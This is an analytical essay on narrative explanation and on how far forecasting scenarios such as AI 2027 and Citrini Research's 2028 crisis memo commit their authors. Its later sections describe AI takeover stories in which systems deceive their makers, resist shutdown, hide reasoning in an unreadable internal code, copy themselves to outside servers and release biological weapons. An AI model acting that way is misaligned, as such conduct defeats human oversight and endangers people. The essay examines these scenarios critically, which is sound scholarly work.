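Roth (2020), in *The Philosophical Structure of Historical Explanation*, makes a stronger claim, that only a narrative can explain some events. He identifies such explanations by four features. The event they explain can be expressed in a narrative sentence, such as one about the start of the Thirty Years War. Historians don't all have to use one standard description of the event. They can't detach the conclusion from the story that supports it, whereas a chemist can report a melting point without the history of the experiment. And the explanations don't add up to one larger account, a point Mink had already made.

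Roth accepts the unusual consequence that there must be several pasts rather than a single fixed one. He thinks evidence still constrains what historians can write, but he expects that judging many histories will "turn less on questions of fact than on framing".

The main objection comes from Woodward's theory. We need later knowledge to describe the events of 1618 as the start of a long war, but once we have described them that way, we can ask about their causes in the ordinary way. Roth could answer that most of the explanation lies in choosing the description, and sometimes it does. When A asks why the city abandoned its barrier and B asks why the barrier had one bad night, they are explaining different things. But they can still agree on a plainer question, such as why the gates did not close at ten past two on the morning of 9 January. If they never agree on one, a better narrative from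 either of them is unlikely to help.

### Excluding the alternatives

Hempel's radiator suggests a test that doesn't require general laws. A narrative explains an event to the extent that it rules out alternatives the record could have supported. The writer has to make a claim that the documents could have contradicted but instead support.

*Predicting The Past* (2026) describes a narrative that failed this test. Britain owed the United States large debts after the First World War. At least one historian concluded that the issue was effectively settled in 1940, when Churchill and Roosevelt formed a close personal relationship. This account has the kind of ending Velleman describes, with a quarrel giving way to friendship. Without direct evidence, it was also an implicit prediction about what had happened, and so about what researchers would find. Recent discoveries in archives on both sides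 of the Atlantic show that the debts, which are still unpaid, went on causing diplomatic tension for decades.

That historian at least made a claim that could turn out to be false. Prescott-Couch reports that critics complain narratives seldom mention alternative hypotheses, let alone the evidence for preferring one to another. Suppose a real barrier has failed, and A blames a budget cut while B blames a fault in the original steel. Nobody has opened the maintenance logs. A and B agree that the logs are 90% likely to show corrosion getting worse after the cut if A is right, and 20% likely if B is right. Finding that pattern would multiply the odds in favour of A's account by 4.5, and not finding it would divide them by 8.

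If A would instead explain clean logs as a cover-up, with no separate reason to suspect one, A's story fits whatever is in the logs. It may still feel more complete than B's because it accounts for every document. But if each finding is as likely on A's story as on B's, the likelihood ratio is 1 and reading the logs can't help anyone decide between the two stories.

Several things can weaken the test. A writer who has already read the logs can choose a rival explanation that the logs happen to rule out. The council may have thrown away the pages that mattered. Ruling out faulty steel still leaves other causes, including some that nobody has thought of. The test is most convincing when a historian names the strongest rival explanation before a closed archive opens, and when the people who favour that explanation agree on what the archive ought to contain.

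### Histories of the future

Some writers describe the future as if looking back on it. In Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), a man falls asleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes in 2000. His host explains that private monopolies merged until the nation owned everything, and that the process could not have ended any other way. Bellamy had no more evidence for this than his readers did, but the host presents it as history that everyone knows.

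Narrative sentences produce much of this effect. A version of the flood story might have a narrator in 2050 who writes, "The city lost its barrier on the night of the 2027 budget vote." In a real history, such a sentence depends on two real events and some reason to connect them. Here the author has invented both events and the connection, and the past tense leaves no natural place to express uncertainty about them.

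Danto criticised philosophers who claimed to know the plot of history as a whole, including the part that hadn't happened yet. *Danto's Dialectic* describes his attempt to show that this idea of historical knowledge is incoherent and violates the conditions that make such knowledge possible. A forecaster can avoid the charge by offering a scenario as a guess. But readers still learn the outcome before they judge how likely it was, as Fischhoff's participants did. The effect may be weaker when they know that the outcome is invented, though people in other experiments became more confident of an election result just by imagining it.

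The narrator of 2050 also knows which events of the 2020s mattered. If three warnings about hinges appear in the first chapter, readers assume they will matter later. The author doesn't have the narrator's hindsight and, like the diplomats who sent the cables, faces all 200 warnings without knowing which ones will prove important.

Story form also does not supply a record. A historian's readers can ask to see the council's minutes. A scenario may quote minutes too, and its narrator may even consider and reject another explanation of the flood, but the author made up the minutes and could have written different ones. The story can then appear to pass the test for excluding alternatives even though no document could have contradicted it.

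Looking back does have a practical use, because an author who starts from the flood has to say what happened before it, and before that, until the story reaches the present. This can reveal a step that a forecaster working forwards would have missed, or show that there is no believable way to get from the present to the flood.

Readers can get more from such a story by rewriting its narrative sentences as conditional predictions. "The city lost its barrier on the night of the 2027 budget vote" becomes "If the council cuts the maintenance budget in 2027, the barrier will be at least twice as likely to fail by 2050." B can compare this with what happened to barriers in other cities after similar cuts. The author can also say what the hinges should look like by 2030 if the story is broadly right, and what they should look like if B is right, so that an inspector can open the housing that year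 and check.

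## Whether the author of a forecasting scenario vouches for it

If the flood story's author predicts that the hinges will rust by 2030 and they don't, the author was wrong. It is less clear what would make the author wrong about the story itself, because a reader may not know how much of it the author believes.

Whether a writer vouches for a forecasting scenario matters because people rely on testimony for much of what they know. Someone who testifies takes responsibility for the truth of what they say, while someone who only asks readers to imagine a flood does not. Scenario writers often do both in the same paragraph.

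### Assertion inside a story

If an engineer asserts that each gate weighs 300 tonnes, it makes sense to ask how she knows, and to complain if the gates weigh 200. Neither response makes sense if a novelist writes that it was raining when the mayor woke up, because the novelist has only invited readers to imagine the rain.

On Stacie Friend's view of fiction as a genre, a novel can contain assertions and a history can invite readers to imagine. Kathleen Stock argues that an author can intend readers both to imagine something and to believe it on the author's word. A sentence in the flood story about the weight of the real gates could work this way. Gregory Currie and Anna Ichino link what readers come to believe from fiction to their trust in the author, but even a trusting reader needs to know which sentences the author vouches for.

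Readers of historical novels can usually guess which parts the author vouches for, because they expect the streets to be real and the dialogue to be invented. Forecasting scenarios have no such settled conventions. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalls a workshop where people wrote short stories about the future of AI. Some, including him, wrote timelines with dated events. Others wrote something closer to ordinary fiction, such as a day in the life of a woman with an AI husband.

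### What an author can answer for

The flood story's author might claim that every event in it will happen, down to the hour of the power cut. A more cautious author might claim only that the barrier will fail in roughly this way at roughly this time. Another might have no opinion on whether the barrier will fail, but claim that a power cut would leave the gates open. The weakest claim is that nothing rules the story out.

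If the barrier holds for twenty years, the claim about every event is false and the claim about the general course looks weak. The claim about the mechanism could still be true, and B could test it next week by cutting the power during a drill.

### AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and four co-authors published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI systems surpass humans at all tasks by the end of 2027. In the summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, they call it their "best guess" about what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like.

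Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that he and his co-authors were not trying to entertain anyone or to prove that everyone would die. Five people worked on the scenario for more than half a year, and over a hundred people commented on a draft. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging, and the authors joke that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours".

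Kokotajlo says the content was still the team's best guess. But vivid detail can make an outcome seem more likely, so Alexander's rewriting may have left readers more confident than the authors were, even if he added no new claims.

The authors don't vouch for every event in the scenario. In it, Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election, but Kokotajlo says they are "super uncertain" about this and aren't confident that Vance will even run. He says the probability of "literally this scenario" is "extremely small", though he expects many broad similarities between the story and what happens.

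They also consider the forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027, AI systems in the story start to speed up AI research dramatically, and the authors think that year's progress could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster.

### The likeliest path and the median date

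"Best guess" can mean the single most probable story or an estimate in the middle of the range. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why these differ. Kokotajlo's team repeatedly imagined the most plausible next step, which led to a story in which humans lose control around the end of 2027. But the commentator puts the median, the date that is as likely to be too early as too late, at about 2030 or 2031.

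For example, suppose a simple repair to the flood barrier has four steps, done one after another. Each step has a 70% chance of taking one month and a 30% chance of taking five, regardless of how long the others take.

| Delayed steps | Total time | Possible stories | Probability of each | Probability of this total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 1 | 8 months | 4 | 10% | 41% |
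| 2 | 12 months | 6 | 4% | 26% |
| 3 | 16 months | 4 | 2% | 8% |
| 4 | 20 months | 1 | 1% | 1% |

Someone who chooses the most likely outcome at every step will write that the repair took four months. This is the most probable single story, but there is a 76% chance that the repair takes longer, and the median repair time is eight months.

The commentator thinks a war, a terrorist attack or strict regulation could delay AI development by more than a lucky breakthrough could speed it up. Adding one of these events to AI 2027 would make the story less "unrealistically smooth", but that particular event would probably not happen. The commentator therefore expects AI 2027 to seem too fast in hindsight, and wishes the authors had warned readers of this more visibly.

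AI 2027 uses the word "median" for how quickly AI systems improve during 2027, not for the year in which this happens. Anyone who takes 2027 as the authors' median date attributes to them a claim they didn't make. The difference is easy to miss, though, and the authors should expect this misreading because they put the year in the title.

### How the forecasts have done

Part of Kokotajlo's reputation rests on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post he wrote in 2021. His interviewer, Jasmine Sun, reread it and found it resembled the present in some ways. For example, people can now make a personal website by typing a sentence, and confusing reports of AI deception are common. Kokotajlo also speculated that companies would train chatbots to give dull official answers about their feelings, and that users would then demand more personality. He says he got "a bunch of stuff wrong" and that dozens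 of other people could have done just as well.

These are impressions rather than a score, and people tend to remember a striking success better than a vague failure. To judge the post properly, a reader would need a list of all its predictions and their results.

Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, came closer to this with AI 2027. They graded its predictions for 2025 and concluded that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. In July 2026 they revised this to "more like 75%". If progress stayed at 65% to 75% of the predicted pace, events that the scenario places at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen about 43 to 49 months after publication, between late 2028 and spring 2029. This estimate is rough because the scenario depends on progress accelerating sharply in 2027.

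A story built from the most likely steps will usually move faster than real events, so a slower pace doesn't show that the authors' median was wrong. But if they would have counted a pace of 100% as a success and can also explain 65%, the score isn't a severe test. It would have been a better test if they had said in 2025 what pace would make them doubt their view of AI.

The authors also graded themselves. A grader has to decide which predictions are precise enough to count, how much weight each deserves and how to combine the results into a single measure of pace, and a generous one could use these decisions to improve the score. They reported a shortfall, and other people can repeat the exercise, which is somewhat reassuring. A larger limitation is that 2025 tested the part of the scenario that mostly extended existing trends, not the claim that AI research will soon speed itself up.

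### A memo from June 2028

The investment research firm Citrini Research published *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, a scenario written with Alap Shah, on 22 February 2026. It takes the form of a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. Companies have replaced office workers with AI, and those workers now spend less. The companies that sell to them then cut more jobs and buy more AI, in a loop with "no natural brake".

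The memo contains invented Bloomberg headlines with exact figures. In one, growth in Mastercard's purchase volume slows from 5.9% to 3.4% in early 2027. The memo's narrator mentions a friend who lost a $180,000 job at Salesforce and now earns $45,000 as an Uber driver.

Citrini wrote above the story, "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." It hoped to prepare readers better for "left tail risks" (unlikely but very bad outcomes). According to a summary of Odd Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), a podcast with the firm's founder, the scenario had a probability of 10–15%. The full story with all its details must be far less likely than that, by the conjunction rule, so the figure presumably refers to any crisis broadly like it.

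Some journalists nevertheless treated the memo as a forecast. Invezz announced in the headline of *Citrini research* (2026) that the S&P 500 was "to drop 38%" by June 2028. Lichtenberg wrote in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026) that Citrini "predicts a bloodbath in private credit". People who read only the coverage could easily have missed the disclaimer.

### How far the memo moved the market

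The social media post that launched the memo had 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). On Monday 23 February, the S&P 500 fell by 1% and the Dow Jones by 1.7%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

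But investors had other reasons to sell. Newser's *Dow Drops 822 Points After Trump Ramps Up New Tariffs* (2026) put the tariffs first and worries about AI second. Horner's *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns* (2026) also linked the fall in software stocks such as IBM to new programming capabilities that the AI company Anthropic had announced for Claude Code.

The timing is some evidence against the memo as the main cause, but it doesn't settle the question. The memo had been online since Sunday, yet Sosnick (2026) noted in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* that the S&P 500 opened almost unchanged on Monday and briefly rose before it fell. However, many investors may not have read the memo until Monday.

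The best sign of an effect is the 6.6% fall in DoorDash shares that TRT Haber's *Yapay Zeka'nın geleceği raporu, finans devlerinin hisselerini vurdu* reported. DoorDash delivers restaurant meals, and the memo calls it the "poster child" for companies that AI agents would ruin. Neither tariffs nor a better programming tool would obviously hurt it so much. Greater confidence would require comparing DoorDash with similar companies that Citrini hadn't named.

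Even if the memo caused the whole fall, most investors may not have believed it. In the story, the S&P 500 peaks near 8,000 and then loses 38%, which would leave it near 4,960, about 28% below its level before the memo came out. An investor who raised the probability of this crisis by just under four percentage points, and changed no other expectations about the market, would value the index about 1% lower. Other investors may have sold only because they expected nervous readers to sell.

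Van Geelen told Bloomberg that the reaction surprised him and that he wouldn't have made the memo free if he had expected it. Oninvest quotes him as calling it a "starting point" for investors who were already worried.

### The rebuttal from Citadel Securities

The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) published a rebuttal by Frank Flight two days after the memo. He wrote that economists struggle to forecast job growth even two months ahead, yet people seemed to think a hypothetical scenario on Substack could reveal the future of work. As evidence against rapid job losses, he noted that advertised jobs for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that the share of people who used AI at work every day was fairly stable.

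Most of Flight's argument was about the mechanism. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining uses become less profitable. Replacing office workers all at once would also require far more computing power, which would push up its price. Once AI cost more than people for a given task, companies would stop replacing workers, so the loop would have a natural brake after all.

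Flight adds that national output can't keep rising while total demand collapses, because output by definition equals the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. This is correct, but consumption can fall while investment rises, and in the memo companies continue to spend heavily on data centres. Flight accepts that demand could fall if workers lost income and nothing else made up for it, but he thinks this is unlikely. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, likewise thinks AI could cause a recession if the people and firms that lost out were deeply in debt, but he sees no evidence that they are.

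Citrini could reply that it made no prediction, so there was nothing to refute. That would be a fair answer to someone who complained that unemployment was still only 4.3%, but not to the argument about computing costs, because a loop with a natural brake can't run as the memo describes. If Flight is right, Citrini was wrong about the mechanism even if it made no claim about 2028.

### Whether a disclaimer cancels testimony

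It seems reasonable to let authors decide what they commit themselves to. Citrini explicitly told readers not to take the story as a prediction. If readers could hold authors to every scenario despite such disclaimers, few analysts would write about a danger they considered 10% likely, and investors would hear only about outcomes everyone already expected.

The opposing view is that authors also vouch for whatever they lead readers to rely on. Citrini published the story under its own name as a research memo, with exact figures and a narrator who reports them as facts. Lichtenberg notes that the firm had earned a following by spotting good investments in AI and weight-loss drugs. AI 2027 similarly listed its authors' credentials and included research supplements, which some critics think made its story seem inevitable. A one-sentence disclaimer at the top of a 7,000-word essay may not outweigh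 all that, especially as fiction labels seem to have little effect on how much stories persuade people.

The evidence on labels, however, shows what readers come to believe, not what an author has promised them. The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) quotes two economists who read Citrini's memo very differently. Noah Smith called it "just a scary bedtime story", while Tyler Cowen called it "incorrect right off the bat", which makes sense only if Citrini had claimed something.

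Both could be partly right, because the disclaimer doesn't apply equally to every sentence. The narrator says that white-collar workers hold half of American jobs and account for about three-quarters of discretionary consumer spending. These figures describe the present economy, and the mechanism depends on them. A reader has no reason to think Citrini made them up, so Citrini should answer for them as it would in any other report. The Mastercard figures are different because nobody could have known them in February 2026.

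A reader could therefore treat anything a scenario dates before its publication as testimony, and later events as invented unless the author says otherwise. The rule isn't perfect, because the friend in the memo already has her Salesforce job in 2025 but is probably as fictional as her later career with Uber.

| What a reader might hold the author to | AI 2027 | The Citrini memo |
|---|---|---|
| Each event | No | No |
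| The general course | Yes, as a best guess with very uncertain timing | Only as a risk, which the podcast put at 10–15% |
| The mechanism | Yes, with supporting research | Yes, since Citrini said it was "modeling" a scenario |
| The possibility of something similar | Yes | Yes |

Authors' actions can also show what they believe. According to Oninvest, van Geelen admits that Citrini's own model portfolio isn't designed for a financial crisis. That is compatible with a 10–15% risk, but readers who sold their shares because of the memo acted with more confidence in it than its publisher had shown.

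### A record that B can check

Even an author's clear endorsement of a scenario helps only readers who trust the author's judgement. If the flood story's author calls it an honest best guess, A may count that as further evidence. B thinks the author sees negligent officials everywhere and would have made the same guess even if the barrier were sound, so B's estimate hardly changes.

B can doubt the story without thinking the author is lying. If the author swore an oath or staked a career on it, that would mainly show sincerity, which B already accepts. Credentials would help more, but only if B respected whoever awarded them. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. A sceptic could accept that he forecasts ordinary events very well and still doubt that the skill carries over to superhuman AI.

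A record of predictions asks less of B. Suppose the author and B each write down probabilities for five claims about next autumn's gate tests. The author gives each claim 80% and B gives each 20%. A claim that comes true is four times as probable on the author's figures as on B's, and a claim that turns out false is four times as probable on B's. If four of the five come true and the claims are independent, the combined ratio is

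4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × ¼ = 64

in favour of the author's figures. B can work this out without accepting anything the author believes about officials, as long as they agreed beforehand on what would count as a gate failing to close.

If all the gates share one motor, though, a single fault could decide all five tests, so the results would be much weaker evidence. Success with gate tests also doesn't prove that the author is right about a flood, just as a good score for 2025 would not prove that AI research will accelerate in 2027.

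Some of AI 2027's claims are easy for anyone to check. In the scenario, the stock market rises 30% during 2026, and a reader with no opinion about superhuman AI can look up the real figure in January 2027. Citrini's memo contains similar claims, including that American job openings fall below 5.5 million in October 2026. But Citrini said it wasn't making predictions, so it can't take much credit if this happens or much blame if it doesn't. The 10–15% estimate is closer to a forecast readers could score, but they would need to know what counts as the crisis and by what date it would have to happen.

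## What AI takeover scenarios can show readers who reject the risk framework

In one of AI 2027's two endings, an AI system releases biological weapons in major cities in 2030, and humanity dies out. Readers can compare the scenario's figures for 2026 with real ones, but they can't learn from this whether an AI system would ever do such a thing. People who find the ending plausible usually judge it using a risk framework that many experts reject.

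### The risk framework and how people reject it

Companies train a modern AI system by adjusting it repeatedly until it does well on a range of tasks, rather than by writing down everything it should aim at. According to the risk framework, a capable system may therefore acquire goals its makers did not intend. A goal here means a result the system reliably works towards, as a chess program works towards checkmate, and doesn't imply feelings.

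An AI system is less likely to reach its goal, whatever that goal is, if someone switches it off or retrains it, so it may resist correction. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. People might be unable to stop such a system if it were also much more capable than they are.

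In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs formed two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Thirty-seven percent of the experts agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. But 51% expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and opinions may have changed since, so these percentages are a rough guide.

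Other experts reject the framework, or at least its urgency, because of timing. In the same survey, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (defined as AI that beats the best human scientists at research) is too far off to worry about. Other critics object to the kind of evidence offered. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public assesses risks, quotes a newspaper article that dismissed extinction by AI as "a purely hypothetical risk". Someone who holds this view may have no opinion about what AI systems will do, but thinks that thought experiments can't settle the question.

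Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments, since experts who were less familiar with instrumental convergence were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and it could also arise because people who find the worry silly don't read about it.

### Takeover without a villain, and with one

AI 2027 is one of a small number of AI takeover stories. Another is the long story about an AI called Sable in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Sable copies itself out of its maker's computers, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually engineers a plague. They offer the story as one illustration of how people could lose, much as a chess player can be sure of losing to a strong program without knowing which moves it will make.

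The writer Gwern Branwen's "Clippy" story (2022) follows a system that reads about a fictional AI obsessed with making paperclips and begins to act as if it were that AI. Gwern links many of the steps in the plot to real research papers.

Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" (2019) has no characters and hardly any plot. In the first half, people use AI to pursue things they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and gradually lose the ability to pursue what they wanted, such as less crime. In the second half, AI systems that have learned to seek influence behave well until a crisis, when many of them fail together.

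A reader who is sure that AI will remain a tool can accept much of the first half of Christiano's scenario, because it only requires people to set their tools the wrong targets. One of Field's respondents thought the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI instead of "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* similarly said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, but this doesn't show that it is the greatest risk. Sable is easier to remember than a misleading crime statistic, and readers may judge the danger of each by how easily they remember it.

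### Sorting the claims in AI 2027

In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems, each helping to build the next. The company finds it can't be sure of controlling them, but continues because China is close behind. One of the systems, Agent-4, deceives its makers, and its successor helps run the world before wiping out humanity.

A reader can't accept or reject all this at once, because the story contains at least five kinds of claim.

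| Kind of claim | Example | What a reader who rejects the framework can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | An AI system copies itself to outside servers | A new possibility to look into |
| Conditional mechanism | If AI does much of the work of AI research, progress speeds up | An if–then claim to test without granting the "if" |
| Dated prediction | By late July 2027, 10% of Americans consider an AI "a close friend" | A way to score the authors |
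| Premise of the framework | Training gives systems "drives" that can turn them against their makers | The exact claim in dispute |
| Bare stipulation | The AI chooses biological weapons | Nothing about the real world |

AI takeover scenarios can be useful to readers who have never considered the possibilities they describe. In *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, a reader who enjoyed the scenario doubts that its AI system Agent-2 could hide on other computers, because so few computers could run it that their administrators would surely notice. A commenter replied with an estimate that each copy would need about one ten-millionth of the world's AI chips, and that a lot of servers have that many. A sceptic can check this estimate without deciding whether any AI system would try to escape.

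The best part of a scenario is often its explanation of how one development would lead to another. In the story, AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster by early 2026. The same post asks why the figure isn't 10%, since in its author's experience software companies are held back more by organisation than by programming. Suppose AI makes part of the work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If that part is a third of the work, the whole job takes 70% as long and progress is about 43% faster. If it is a tenth, progress is only about 10% faster. The disagreement is then largely about how researchers spend their day, which somebody could measure.

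The dated predictions in *AI 2027* test its forecast of the pace of change. In 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called it unlikely that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of that year. The scenario's authors have since graded overall progress at 65% to 75% of the pace they predicted, so a sceptic who expected almost no progress has to explain why there was more. But even if every prediction through 2026 came true, AI could still become an extremely powerful tool that does what people tell it.

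The premises of AI 2027 are hard to find because they are mixed with ordinary description. AI 2027 says that training "bakes in a basic personality" and drives. For example, an agent that understands its task clearly is more likely to succeed, so training strengthens a tendency to seek clear understanding. This is a reasonable argument about tendencies, but it is a much larger step to an Agent-4 that deceives people to protect its own goals. Marcus calls this part "pure storytelling" and says that models have had to follow instructions for years without developing drives in any deep sense. The plot can't show who is right, because Agent-4 was written by people who already found the premise believable. Readers can learn from its behaviour what those people think, but it gives them no further reason to agree.

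Some stipulations could change without affecting the argument, such as the use of biological weapons rather than another method. Others matter more than they seem to. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* finds that most scenes are sober extrapolations from the scene before, but counts three or four places where the scenario introduces science-fiction technology. Agent-4, for example, thinks in "neuralese", an internal code that even the previous system can't understand. If it had to reason in plain English, its makers might have caught it. A reader who rejects a stipulation should check whether the ending still follows without it.

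### "I can't see how it would happen"

A sceptic who says this may mean that software has no hands, or that nobody would let it near a laboratory. A scenario can answer either objection quite well. Sable pays people to do things, and Agent-4 works for a company and a government that want its help. But the sceptic may instead not see why a system would turn on its makers, and a story in which one simply does so doesn't explain why.

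A story about how an AI takeover would happen should move a sceptic only so far if it gives them no reason to believe the framework's premises. Suppose a sceptic gives those premises a 2% chance of being true and thinks the kind of takeover in the story requires them. A brilliant story might raise the sceptic's estimate of the chance of takeover, if the premises are true, from 5% to 90%. The overall probability would then rise from 0.1% to 1.8%, a large increase, but no story about mechanisms alone could raise it above 2%.

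Sorting the claims also shows that critics who all call the scenario unrealistic may disagree with one another. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* describes the scene where most human researchers become useless as fairly plausible but decades too early. Marcus objects to the agents' drives and to the missing explanation of how each agent gets built. The blog post *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026) accepts that nobody can predict how such systems will behave and that companies will race ahead anyway, and it treats the timeline as a minor problem. It says "OK – add 20 years to the scenario" and asks whether that makes readers feel much better. The delay shouldn't reassure readers who accept those premises, while those who reject them had no reason to be alarmed by the earlier date either.

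### The critics and the authors' replies

Marcus's main complaint is that AI 2027 convinces readers through narrative technique rather than forecasting. He says that AI 2027 moves from technical matters to politics just where an explanation is due. For example, it describes the President seeing Agent-3 in a briefing without explaining how OpenBrain built it. In the scenario, Agent-2 improves because datacentres full of its copies produce synthetic training data. Marcus replies that this works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but that nobody knows how to produce reliable data about things like the effects of a tariff.

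This criticism is strong because it identifies missing mechanisms, which a reader can ask the authors to supply. His arithmetic is less persuasive. He imagines that the story depends on eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, which gives a probability of about 4 in 100 billion. He admits that he assumes independence for simplicity, but these developments would make one another more likely, and the result applies only to a takeover that needs all eight. Kokotajlo had already said that this exact scenario was extremely unlikely.

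Marcus accepts part of the framework. He thinks it is possible, but far from certain, that AI systems will try to take control, and he shares the authors' worry that nobody is ready. He also fears that the story will speed up the race the authors warn about, by making superintelligence look inevitable and attracting money to the companies trying to build it. If he is right, that is a reason not to publish such stories, but it isn't evidence about whether they are true.

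A second line of criticism concerns the model behind the scenario's dates. The model tracks the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. In one of its two main versions, this length first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A physicist who worked through the code pointed out what follows:

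4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The curve reaches an infinite task length after 45 months, whatever the starting length. An AI that could only manage 15-nanosecond tasks would get there on the same day as one that could manage 15-minute tasks. The curve could still be a fair approximation for a year or two, but in that case the authors need a reason to prefer it to other curves, and the critic found their reasons weak. The authors also fixed the 10% figure without allowing for uncertainty.

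Eli Lifland, who worked on the model, accepted some of these points. He agreed to drop one supporting argument, and an updated version allowed for uncertainty about the 10%. He still disagreed about method, and the critic thought most of the objections still applied after the update. The dispute changes little for a reader who rejects the framework, because a model of when AI will be able to do research, good or bad, doesn't show whether AI will be dangerous.

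The most general objection is that a narrative is not evidence, because somebody can always write another with a different ending. One critic gives an example from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a parable in which a king threatens to kill alchemists who fail to make gold, along with their villages, and many try anyway. The critic took the gold to stand for godlike AI, which companies can't build, and the king's threat for bankruptcy. The authors meant the gold to stand for AI that shares human values, and the threat for extinction. The parable fits both readings, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

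The usual reply is that governments can't always wait for evidence. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned from a large group of experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may waste effort and acting late may be impossible. A government may therefore have to act on a risk it can't yet estimate well, but that doesn't make the parable evidence.

### Two groups of forecasters

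In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute arranged a long discussion between 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. After weeks of reading and discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other, which suggests that unfamiliarity with each other's arguments wasn't the main reason they disagreed. The study later appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

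These figures correspond to odds of 1 to 4 and about 1 to 830. A sceptic would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 208 to reach the concerned group's estimate, and argument between well-informed people seems unlikely to supply that.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether, before 2030, an independent evaluator would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Yet they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. Much of their disagreement was about how to treat an unprecedented claim. A sceptic may start from how rarely anything has come close to wiping out humanity, while a concerned forecaster may start from how rarely a less capable species has kept control over a more capable one.

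Sceptics and people worried about AI risk were much closer in their views of the distant future. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) reports that even some sceptics think there is a real chance of a catastrophe in the next thousand years. These sceptics may object less to a takeover scenario's premises than to its speed. They might learn more from a scenario that takes two centuries and explains why nobody fixed the problem in that time.

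The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how typical such deadlock is. But it suggests that a scenario that only presents familiar arguments in a livelier form is unlikely to persuade a well-informed sceptic.

### Experiments on AI-risk messages

No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of a takeover story by giving one group the story and another the same claims without characters or a plot. Field came closest, randomly assigning the experts in his survey to read a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a warning by Stuart Russell, a warning by Bill Joy, or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not significantly, and the scenario did no better than the magazine article.

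Field thinks this shows how firmly experts hold their worldviews, but it may only reflect the study's small size. Just 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and comparisons between groups of that size usually miss differences below about 0.6 standard deviations. The average effect of a film or television story is less than half that.

Larger experiments have used headlines and articles. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total. In two of them, headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. People rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so some may have become more convinced that AI could cause it without thinking AI more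 likely to do so. The researchers noticed this ambiguity and added separate questions, but the clearest effects were still on capability.

As a check on their main experiment, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. It was unclear whether they also became more worried about losing control of AI, the question closest to the framework's premises. The researchers measured that worry with different statements before and after reading, which makes a change harder to detect.

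Arguments for AI risk may not differ much in their effect. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, they all got average ratings between 2 and 3 for how compelling they were, and so did a control argument. An appeal to expert opinion was the least effective.

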